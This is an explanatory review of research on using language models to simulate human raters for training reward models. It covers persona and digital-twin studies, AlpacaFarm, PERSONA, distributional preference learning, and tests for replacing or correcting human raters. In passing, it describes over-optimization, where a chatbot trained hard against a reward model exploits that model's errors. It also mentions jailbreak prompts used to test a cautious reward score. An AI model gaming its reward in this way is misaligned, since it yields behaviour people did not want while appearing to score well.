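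Estimating a group's average works best when ratings serve only as measurements. A developer deciding which replies to send to human reviewers can reasonably use an estimate and judge it by its error. But if the ratings are supposed to give a group some say in how a chatbot behaves, a more accurate estimate doesn't give the group any more say. The practical case for estimation is also weakest for some of the people developers most often leave out. Members of rare groups are expensive to recruit, but models also tend to make larger errors for these groups, and only ratings from their members can show how large those errors are.

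## Simulating particular raters from their own past judgments

If every simulated rater answered exactly as one real rater would, the pool would have the right spread, group differences and joint structure. Several research teams have tried to build such raters by giving a model information about real individuals. None of the copies is exact, so the pool's accuracy depends on what information the model gets and how the copying errors combine across raters.

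### Identity, attributes and values

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and, in DICES-350, the safety of chatbot replies. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. When the model predicted how the same people would rate new texts, the attributes helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. Giving the model both was no real improvement on the ID number alone.

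An ID number only lets the model connect one rater's ratings during training and learn, for example, that rater 72 tolerates swearing. The attributes worked in much the same way. They helped most with raters whose combination of attributes was unique, and brought no consistent gain with raters who shared a common combination. For people absent from the training data, both attributes and ID numbers gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone. The model had learned about individuals but very little about how people of a given age, gender, race and education rate texts.

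ID numbers also brought the predicted distribution of ratings closer to the real one on texts that divided people. But an ID number doesn't help with raters the model hasn't trained on. For them, a developer can include in the prompt some of their past ratings or a description of the values those ratings suggest.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short "value profile", with entries such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, trained on other raters, then predicted the person's remaining ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the average prediction penalty, which is the same negative logarithm used in Bradley-Terry training. Suppose the model gives a rater's real answer a probability of 0.50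 with no information, 0.60 with past ratings and 0.57 with a value profile. The penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51 with the ratings and to 0.56 with the profile, so the profile keeps about 72% of the useful information.

Past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles. On the four largest datasets, the real profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics added little except on an opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted many answers.

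Sorting the DICES-990 raters into two profiles kept 60% of the useful information, and a finer sorting into four produced profiles that were spread almost evenly across demographic groups. The two profiles mostly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it. That is largely a difference in severity, which cancels out when a reward model compares two replies, so much of what makes these raters predictable would be of little use for reward modeling.

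Sorensen and colleagues also used 100 value profiles as a simulated population to predict how often two raters would agree on each item in three other datasets. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement. But each item had only about five human ratings, so even a perfect simulation would have scored poorly.

Descriptions of real people can also help without any past ratings. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) reports that personas containing people's values and identity, but no demographics, match or beat fuller ones and show less demographic bias. But a description may still leave simulated raters too alike. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used an older model, Llama 2, with personas modeled on the six people who had labeled tweets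 about Brexit for hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.35 among the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the personas, depending on the model's temperature setting.

### Copying people who compare chatbot replies

*PERSONAJUDGE* tested the use of past judgments on the kind of data used to train reward models. Its 32 professional annotators chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies, or answered "neutral". Each task had 21 raters (ten people did both), and each rater made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Three raters judged each conversation. The researchers set aside 60 judgments from each set of 100 for testing and drew examples from the other 40.

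The researchers prompted the model to imitate the person and gave it one, two, four or eight examples, each containing a conversation, the two replies and the person's choice. Some versions added a log of the person's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Others added the person's own explanation, recorded while they watched a replay of the session. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which reply they would choose. The table shows how often the simulated choice matched the real one, averaged over four models from 2024 and 2025.

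| Information in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Including explanations improved the results, but including interface logs worsened them. The researchers' recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples.

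The researchers checked whether the examples conveyed anything specific to the rater by comparing these predictions with ones based on other raters' examples. Using the right person's examples raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.7% on harmlessness and from 47.1% to 51.5% on helpfulness, so the models evidently learned a little about each individual. A single example gave no advantage on harmlessness, but the advantage grew with more examples.

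Simple rules predicted individual judgments as well as the simulation did, or better. Where at least two of the three raters agreed, predicting the majority choice for everyone matched 79.8% of individual judgments on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the simulation. The majority rule has an unfair advantage because it uses human answers to the test items, including the one being predicted. But the simulation also did no better, statistically, than always predicting each person's most frequent answer, which matched 50.2% and 46.4%.

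*PERSONAJUDGE* scores raters one at a time, so it gives only indirect evidence on whether the simulation preserved their disagreement. People departed from the majority in 20% of judgments on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. The simulation matched 37% and 36% of these dissenting judgments, while random guessing among three answers would match 33%. The paper presents this as a success because always predicting the majority would match none of them. The simulation also departed from the majority more often when the person had done so. However, any conversation with a dissenter has divided people, so a model might depart from the majority there no matter whom it was imitating.

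The simulations were also undecided less often than people. On helpfulness, people answered "neutral" 31% of the time and the simulations 11% to 15%, depending on the model. Without examples, the models almost never answered "neutral". The more often a person disagreed with the other raters, the less accurate their simulation tended to be (a correlation of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). A pool built this way would therefore represent dissenters worst, although they are the main reason to simulate individuals.

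### Interviews and digital twins

Survey researchers have much more detailed records of individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews about their lives. The simulated people answered the General Social Survey, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes further tests with a personality questionnaire, economic games and experiments. The real participants did everything twice, two weeks apart, which allowed the researchers to adjust for people's own inconsistency:

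normalized accuracy = accuracy of the simulation / accuracy of the person's own earlier answers

The simulation scored 0.85 on the General Social Survey. This score is the share of people's answers that the simulation matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% of all answers scores 0.85.

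*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the study's scores as 0.83 with interviews, 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. Human–AI Coevolution's *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a catalogue entry for the study, adds a score of 0.82 for survey answers alone. Two-hour interviews thus scored 0.09 higher than demographics alone, and survey answers scored almost as high as interviews.

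Normalized accuracy gives a simulation credit even for answers that nearly everyone gives. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show how much this matters in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions. Researchers call simulations built from such records digital twins. The twins' accuracy was 72.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 89% of the 81.6 that people reached when they answered again. Predicting the average answer of the other participants, which uses no information about the individual, scored higher, at 75.6, or 93%.

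*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) invited people from the same dataset to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. It compared their answers with three sets of simulated answers generated by GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
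| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers would have an accuracy of 0.629. The correlation is the better test of individual simulation because the researchers calculated it across people for each outcome, so predicting the average answer for everyone doesn't raise it. One measure can change without the other. In an example from the paper, two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both have an average error of one point, but only the twins reproduce the difference between the two people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

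Ahn and colleagues also used questions that people answered twice to measure how much variation the twins could have reproduced. About 61% of the variation in people's answers to the same question was stable. Of that, 6 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 55 came from how particular people responded to particular questions. The twins recovered about a tenth of this rater-by-item part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so most of what the twins missed wasn't noise.

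The rater-by-item part that the twins recovered came to 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on the other questions. Records seem to help mainly when they bear on the new question. Someone's past judgments of similar replies will probably improve a simulation of their ratings more than a long account of their life.

The twins' weakness at predicting individuals matches what Jia and colleagues found with survey histories. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models infer people's personality scores from text those people had written, and most predictions were close to what one would expect for anyone.

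### Why better individuals can still make a uniform pool

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (ICML 2026) measured the range of preferences across a whole pool. It used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to place about 268,000 Amazon reviewers in a mathematical space according to their preferences, then placed simulated shoppers in the same space. Some of these shoppers were invented, and others were based on a real reviewer's history.

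Using real histories reduced the distance between the simulated and real populations by a factor of about 30, but only 4.6% to 9.4% of real users had a simulated shopper with similar preferences. The similarity between simulated shoppers was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 between matched real users, where 1 means identical directions of preference. The simulations still ranked individual products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, so someone who checked only those rankings would have missed the lack of variety. The study used two openly available models and product reviews, so the exact figures may not apply to ratings of chatbot replies.

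Good individual predictions and a uniform pool are compatible because the best prediction for a person is usually less extreme than the person's real answer. Suppose a rater's past scores were 20 points below average. Part of that gap was chance and part concerned other subjects, so the best prediction for a new reply might be only 5 points below average. If a model makes such predictions for everyone, it will often be right about who is harsher, but all its scores will be close to the average. When r is the correlation between the best predictions and the real scores,

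standard deviation of predictions = r × standard deviation of real scores

With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions have half the human standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved, they have 4% of the human variance.

The twins' answers varied more than this, with a median of 63% of the human standard deviation in Ahn and colleagues' analysis. That is less variation than real people show, but more than the twins' accuracy as predictions justifies. On those figures, when a twin's answer is 10 points above the average twin's, the real person's is only about 3 points above the average person's. Some of the twins' variation therefore reflects the model's assumptions about a profile, which matches the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found.

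Widening the spread doesn't solve this. If the correlation is 0.5, drawing random answers with the right spread around each prediction doubles the expected squared error from 0.75 to 1.5 times the human variance, which is worse than the error of 1 from giving everyone the average answer. Training on people's earlier answers can have a similar effect. In the new studies, it raised the twins' median standard deviation from 63% to 93% of the human one, but the twins became less like the people they represented, as the rater-by-item part they recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation.

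### The cost of copying real people

This method requires human ratings from everyone it simulates. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a choice took just under a minute and an explanation took about five minutes more. Collecting 40 explained judgments from each of 104 raters, the number in DICES-350, would take roughly 400 hours, or about 65 hours for choices alone. Accuracy improved little after four examples, so a developer might manage with fewer than 40 per rater. The simulated raters could then judge any number of new replies.

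Copying also does little for people whom developers struggle to recruit, since simulating an Indigenous rater this way requires judgments from a real one. Peng and colleagues found that copies were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so the same number of recruits from other groups would produce less accurate copies. The records also raise privacy concerns. Sorensen and colleagues note that people may not want a model to infer and expose their values, and suggest letting them edit their own profiles.

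Once a developer has the ratings, a language model may not be the best way to use them. Ahn and colleagues fitted a conventional regression to the records behind the twins. It explained 9.0% of the variation between individuals in the new studies and 15.4% in the original dataset, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models. The regression was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which the language models didn't have, so a developer can't fit it for replies that nobody has rated.

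## Reward models trained on simulated disagreement

AlpacaFarm (2023) and the PERSONA test bed (2024) both generated training data for reward models from simulated raters. AlpacaFarm simulated the raters with varied prompts and random errors, while PERSONA used invented people.

### Random disagreement in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that users could compare training methods cheaply before paying for human ratings. Its 13 simulated raters were different prompts for three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. Two of the prompts told GPT-4 to favour long or short replies, but none described a kind of person. For training, the software also reversed a quarter of the choices at random. Dubois and colleagues measured variability by how often one choice differed from the majority of three others.

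| Source of the choices | Share differing from the majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated raters | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated raters, a quarter of choices reversed | 0.43 |

The reversals raised the pool's figure above the human one. The human figure may be lower than it would be for people in general, because the researchers kept only crowdworkers who had agreed with their own choices more than 70% of the time.

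The added variability reproduced a problem called over-optimization. A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like, so a chatbot trained hard enough to raise its reward eventually exploits the reward model's errors. When the reward model was trained on choices from humans or the noisy pool, further training of the chatbot first raised and then lowered its win rate, which is how often raters preferred its replies to Davinci003's. With choices from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, which would mislead a researcher into training for too long.

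Most of this effect came from the random reversals. When Dubois and colleagues left them out, the win rate kept rising with the 13 raters too. They also chose a 25% reversal rate because it was the lowest they tried that caused over-optimization, so the resemblance to human data partly results from that choice and doesn't show that people disagree at random.

Training a chatbot on the realistic pool's choices also failed to improve it. When people judged the results, its win rate was 43%, about the same as the 44% it had before this training. Training on the single GPT-4 prompt's choices gave 50%, and training on human choices gave 55%. AlpacaFarm still served its purpose, since its ranking of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

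A short calculation shows what the reversals do. If a share p of the raters prefers reply A, the share after the reversals is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Every share moves halfway toward 50%, so a majority of 80% becomes 65% and a unanimous pool splits 75 to 25. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference for the 80% majority falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The winner of each pair stays the same, and so does the order of the replies by Borda count. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore rank the replies exactly as before, by the proof of Siththaranjan and colleagues. But each lead is half as large, so detecting it from limited data takes at least four times as many choices.

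The reversals add no viewpoints, and they blur any that the pool already has. In the DICES conversation about lynching, reversing a quarter of the answers would cut the gap between Black and White raters from 34 points to 17. If two equal groups of raters always disagreed, the same reversals would cut the correlation between one rater's judgments on two replies from 1 to 0.25.

### Preferences assigned to invented people

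In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing viewpoints. They took individual records from a US census survey and added personality scores, values and quirks. GPT-4 removed inconsistent profiles and filled in details such as lifestyle, which left 1,586 invented people. The researchers took their questions from PRISM, keeping 3,868 that GPT-4 predicted people would disagree about.

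GPT-4 first answered each question without a persona, then rewrote the answer to reflect the values in a persona's profile. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer, so they labeled the pairs without having the persona choose. With 200 questions for each persona, this gave 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 later played the personas and compared the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had written those answers to suit the same profiles, so this mostly shows that it is consistent with itself.

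In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write replies using facts about real chatbot users. Three annotators compared these personalized replies with generic ones and judged 54.6% of the personalized replies no better. The annotators were judging on the users' behalf, and the users themselves might have liked the replies more. But if real people reacted similarly to PERSONA's answers, many of its recorded preferences would be wrong.

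Part of the problem is that models overestimate how many facts about a person should affect a reply. Annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a given reply, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The models also agreed with one another more than people did (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.43) but agreed with people at only 0.30, so a second model would be unlikely to catch the first one's mistakes. Models that mentioned personal facts more often when writing also tended to rate such mentions more favorably when judging, although Zhang and colleagues compared only five models.

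In PERSONA's pairs, the rewritten answer is always the preferred one, so a reward model trained on them could predict every choice by learning to recognise rewritten answers, without using the persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which both replies are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The best current reward models struggle with it. PERSONA's recorded pairs also can't be used to measure how much people disagree about one item, because each persona has its own rewritten answers.

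To check the simulation, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people, four for each of 20 personas, who made choices on ten questions while imitating their assigned persona. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and these participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This shows that GPT-4 and a person role-playing from the same profile reach similar conclusions about it, but it doesn't show whether someone who fits the profile would agree.

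One PERSONA profile describes a 73-year-old Filipino who is extremely open to new experiences. A participant who has never met anyone like this has to guess what that person would choose, and may use the same stereotypes as GPT-4, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that personas can resemble outsiders' imitations of a group, which makes this a real possibility. Testing whether the personas resemble the people they describe would mean recruiting older Filipino Americans, asking for their own choices and comparing their whole set of answers with the matching personas' answers.

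Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not match real preferences. Their data are still useful for testing whether a training method can recover preferences the researcher already knows, because that test doesn't require the preferences to belong to any real group.

Many persona studies don't discuss whether their personas resemble the people they represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025, including PERSONA. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative, and 27 (43%) aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". In 38 papers (60%), the setting was entirely artificial, for example because the prompt stated a person's politics in a way that real users rarely would. The review covers many uses of personas besides rating. A paper that doesn't discuss representativeness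 may still have a representative sample, but a developer who reuses its personas has no way to tell.

### How reward models learn from disagreement

Whether an error in the simulated pool matters depends on how the reward model uses disagreement. The simplest pluralistic design fits a separate reward to each demographic group, so it is most vulnerable to errors in the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward minus B's is then 0.20 for women and −0.20 for men. If the simulation triples the gap between the groups, with 65% of women and 35% of men preferring A, these values become 0.62 and −0.62.

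Further training can turn this into a large difference in what people see. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to write A or B, and is trained using the earlier formula with a penalty weight of 0.2, the correct reward for women would make it write A 73% of the time, and the exaggerated reward 96%. With the exaggerated reward, the 45% of women who prefer B would get it only 4% of the time. A gap in the wrong direction would be worse, because the chatbot would favour B for women and A for men.

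A mixture model doesn't need to know which groups matter. It assumes that raters belong to a few hidden types, each with its own rewards, and estimates the types from the choices each rater makes. With two types, the probability of one rater's full set of choices is

P(choices) = w₁ × P(choices if type 1) + w₂ × P(choices if type 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of raters of each type. Training adjusts the shares and both sets of rewards to make everyone's choices as probable as possible. It therefore needs several choices from each rater and a record of who made them.

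In a simple case, raters compare two pairs of responses, each labeled A and B. Half the raters prefer A in both pairs, and the other half prefer B in both. Each rater chooses the response they prefer 90% of the time. The table compares these raters with a simulated pool that reproduces each pair's 50/50 split but draws every answer independently.

| Choices on the two pairs | People in two camps | Independent simulated answers |
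|---|---|---|
| A both times | 41% | 25% |
| B both times | 41% | 25% |
| One of each | 18% | 50% |

A mixture model can begin to recover the two camps from the human choices, and more pairs would make them clearer. The simulated choices look like they come from a single type of rater with no preference between the replies. If simulated raters' answers are too strongly correlated across questions, as they often were in the political surveys, the model will instead find a few sharply opposed types.

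Reward models for individuals also depend on links between one person's answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that uses a person's past choices to write a persona and select the most informative examples for the prompt. *EpiPersona* (2026) represents personal preferences with learned parameters instead of a description. Both methods need past choices that help predict the next one, and a pool of independent answers doesn't provide them.

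Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, looks for disagreement without needing to know who made each choice. It gives each reply a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In the simpler of their two versions, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

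where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A divides people more and has a standard deviation of 2, it wins only 69% of the time. One pair can't show whether A is divisive or just slightly better than B, but comparisons with other replies can. The divisive A would lose 7% of the time even to a much worse reply with a mean of −2, while the uncontroversial A would almost never lose to it.

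Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model was trained without labels showing which standard applied. The researchers then calculated the share of variation in reward that came from differences between replies rather than from disagreement about the same reply. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share showed that the raters were using different standards.

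It also allowed a more cautious score, which ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each reward distribution, so a reply with a high average but a wide spread would score badly. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases, compared with 13% for the cautious score from their other version. The cautious score was almost as accurate on helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

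A simulated pool with too little spread would undermine this caution. In a bell curve, the bottom 1% lies below μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a divisive reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a bland one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their cautious scores are −1.33 and −0.47, so the bland reply ranks higher. If the simulation keeps only a quarter of each standard deviation, about as much as for the simulated Singaporeans, the scores become 0.42 and −0.12, and the divisive reply ranks higher. Random errors have the opposite effect, because the method can't distinguish them from real disagreement. If it were trained on AlpacaFarm's choices, it would attribute a lot of variation to hidden context that was mostly noise.

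Too little disagreement can also make a reward model look better than it is. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict the scores that 14 simulated personas gave to replies. The best model explained 58% of the variance when each reply's score came from one randomly chosen persona, and a similar model explained 70% when the score was the average of all 14. Averaging removed the disagreement and made the scores easier to predict, but nobody compared the simulated scores with human ones.

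Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the simulated ratings in several ways. The models still performed fairly well with random errors of up to 3 points on a 10-point scale. They did worse when some personas scored everything too high or too low, and worst when personas avoided the ends of the scale. These results apply to models that predict scores. A reward model trained on choices between replies would be less affected, because a rater who squeezes every score toward the middle still ranks the replies in the same order.

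### Adding simulated ratings to human ones

Developers could also use simulated ratings to fill gaps in human data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that predicts how a given person will rate a text. For each prediction, the model uses two or three specialised subnetworks, selected partly by the rater's demographics. This design is similar to a jury of reward functions, although the researchers didn't use it to train a chatbot.

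They first checked the simulated ratings separately from the reward models. The table compares the average error of the best persona model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the average error from predicting the dataset's mean rating for everyone. Safety ratings run from 1 to 3 and the others from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | Mean rating for everyone | Llama personas |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 |
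| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Safety (DICES-350) | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.873 | 1.015 |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 |

Using the personas did better than predicting the mean on three tasks and worse on two. The large gain on safety is partly due to the measure, since always predicting the median rating would also give a lower average error than predicting the mean. The other three persona models did better than the mean in only one of 15 comparisons.

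Xu and colleagues then added different amounts of simulated data to the human ratings. They tried training on the simulated ratings first, mixing the two kinds equally, and giving more weight to simulated ratings that seemed trustworthy or came from rare groups. Mixing helped most with offensiveness and safety. It did not clearly help with politeness, and it did not help with doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on the rater's own experience of health care.

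It is unclear how much of the gains came from simulated viewpoints. Ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas selected to add variety, so some of the benefit may have come from more training data. A control that shuffled the personas between ratings would help separate the effect of viewpoints from the effect of more data. Xu and colleagues also measured the error on individual ratings, which can fall even if the predicted ratings become too similar. They recommend using simulated ratings sparingly on personal subjects such as health care, and never as a substitute for human ratings.

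### Whose ratings shape the model

A chatbot's behavior can depend on who rated its training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with human ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies on gender-related subjects, then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings of toxicity wrote less toxic replies than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored higher on that quality than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

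The differences were small, 3 to 5 percentage points, but they show that the choice of raters affects the finished chatbot, so errors in a simulated group could affect it too. The direction of the differences is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini scored the chatbots' replies. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so Black participants may have been rewarding qualities that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't reflect. The study didn't test whether members of each group preferred the chatbot trained on their own group's ratings.

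The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect. Each reply had about three raters, and they disagreed at least slightly on 85% of replies.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

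Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. Their figures partly support this. Using only unanimous ratings discards most of the data, and a majority vote doesn't record how far the minority differs. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show how much the ratings vary. A simulated pool with accurate averages might therefore be enough for reducing toxicity overall.

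Of these studies, only AlpacaFarm had people judge chatbots trained on human choices and on simulated ones, and it used one reward model for everybody. A reward model that represents several viewpoints needs a stricter test. Researchers would train it twice on the same replies, once with human raters and once with simulated ones, and ask members of each group it represents which of the resulting chatbots they prefer.

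## Checking and correcting a simulated pool with human ratings

It is expensive to train a chatbot twice and recruit people from every group to compare the results. A developer can find many faults sooner by comparing the simulated ratings with a modest number of human ones. If three people all rate the same 100 replies, the developer can check whether a model agrees with people about as well as another person would. The developer can then correct the pool's average using another 400 replies with one human rating each. Neither sample is enough to check the differences between groups or how one person's judgments relate to each other.

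### Whether a model can replace one rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for researchers who want to replace human raters with a model. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the other people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the person set aside. (For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the others' scores instead.)
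2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a t-test to check that the model's rate is above the person's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.
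5. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

Passing the test shows that a model is an acceptable single rater, but a pool of such models can still represent a human population poorly. Suppose three of four people call a reply unsafe, and so does the model. When we compare the model with the dissenter, the model agrees with all three of the other people and the dissenter agrees with none. When we compare it with one of the three, both agree with two of the remaining three people, so they tie and the model never loses. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority answer, or the mean for numerical scores,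 but a hundred copies of that model would be unanimous on every reply.

As with predictions of individuals, a simulated rater that reproduces the split among human raters scores worse than one that always gives the most likely answer. Developers who use this score to choose models will therefore tend to pick ones that leave out disagreement. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving minority opinions more weight in subjective tasks, and call for other methods to test whether a model represents a range of opinions.

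*AltRA-Test*, a successor by some of the same researchers, works even when different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and passes the model if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, panels that included the model agreed more than all-human panels did. A stricter variant also fails models that raise agreement too much, but the researchers have tried it only on artificial data.

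They also ran the test separately for each demographic group in DICES-350. Four of 11 models passed when the panels came from all raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, so a pass with the whole pool doesn't guarantee a pass for each group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. These failures don't prove that the models misjudge Latinx views, because a model can also fail when the data are too imprecise to show that it is good enough.

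### Correcting an average

If the simulated ratings are too high or too low, a developer can use a small human sample to correct their average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Later work builds on it, including *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) and, for opinion polls, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026). In its simplest form,

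corrected average = simulated average over all items + average of (human − simulated) over the labeled items

Suppose a simulated pool rates the harmfulness of 10,000 replies from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.60. The developer picks 400 of the replies at random and has a different person rate each one. On these 400, the human ratings average 2.93 and the simulated ratings average 2.63. Adding the difference of 0.30 to the original 2.60 gives a corrected average of 2.90.

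The uncertainty comes from estimating the gap, because the simulated ratings cover every reply. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1.1 across the 400 replies, its standard error is 1.1/√400 = 0.055. The 95% confidence interval is 2.90 ± 0.11, or 2.79 to 3.01. The interval is valid even if the pool is badly biased, as long as the developer chose the 400 replies at random. If they had labeled only the most contested replies, the gap might be different for the rest.

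The simulated ratings add little precision in this example. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 400 people alone would give 2.93 ± 0.12, and matching the corrected interval would take about 476 people. Even with unlimited simulated ratings and the best possible weighting, the method multiplies the value of each human rating by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and simulated ratings across replies. That is 1.19 for a correlation of 0.4 and 1.96 for 0.7. If the correlation is very low, the simulated ratings can make the interval wider than the human ratings alone would, unless the developer gives them less weight.

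The correction changes only the average. Adding 0.30 to every simulated rating would raise the pool's average to 2.90, but if its ratings of a reply had a standard deviation of 0.2, they still would. The gaps between simulated groups and the correlations between replies would also stay the same.

With the right human data, a developer can correct other quantities in the same way. Correcting a group's average requires ratings from that group. Correcting the spread requires ratings from at least two people per reply, since half the average squared difference between two people's ratings estimates the variance. Correcting the correlation between ratings of two replies requires people who rated both. Each correction improves the estimate of one number, but it doesn't change the simulated raters' individual choices, which are what a pluralistic reward model learns from.

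### Checks that need few or no human ratings

Some errors are visible in the simulated answers themselves. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and simulated women rate it at 4, a population made up of these men and women can't average 5. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned this into a test. They had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, on a six-point scale, while answering as men, as women and as an average person. For each claim, they then solved for the share of men, q, in

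average person's rating = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating

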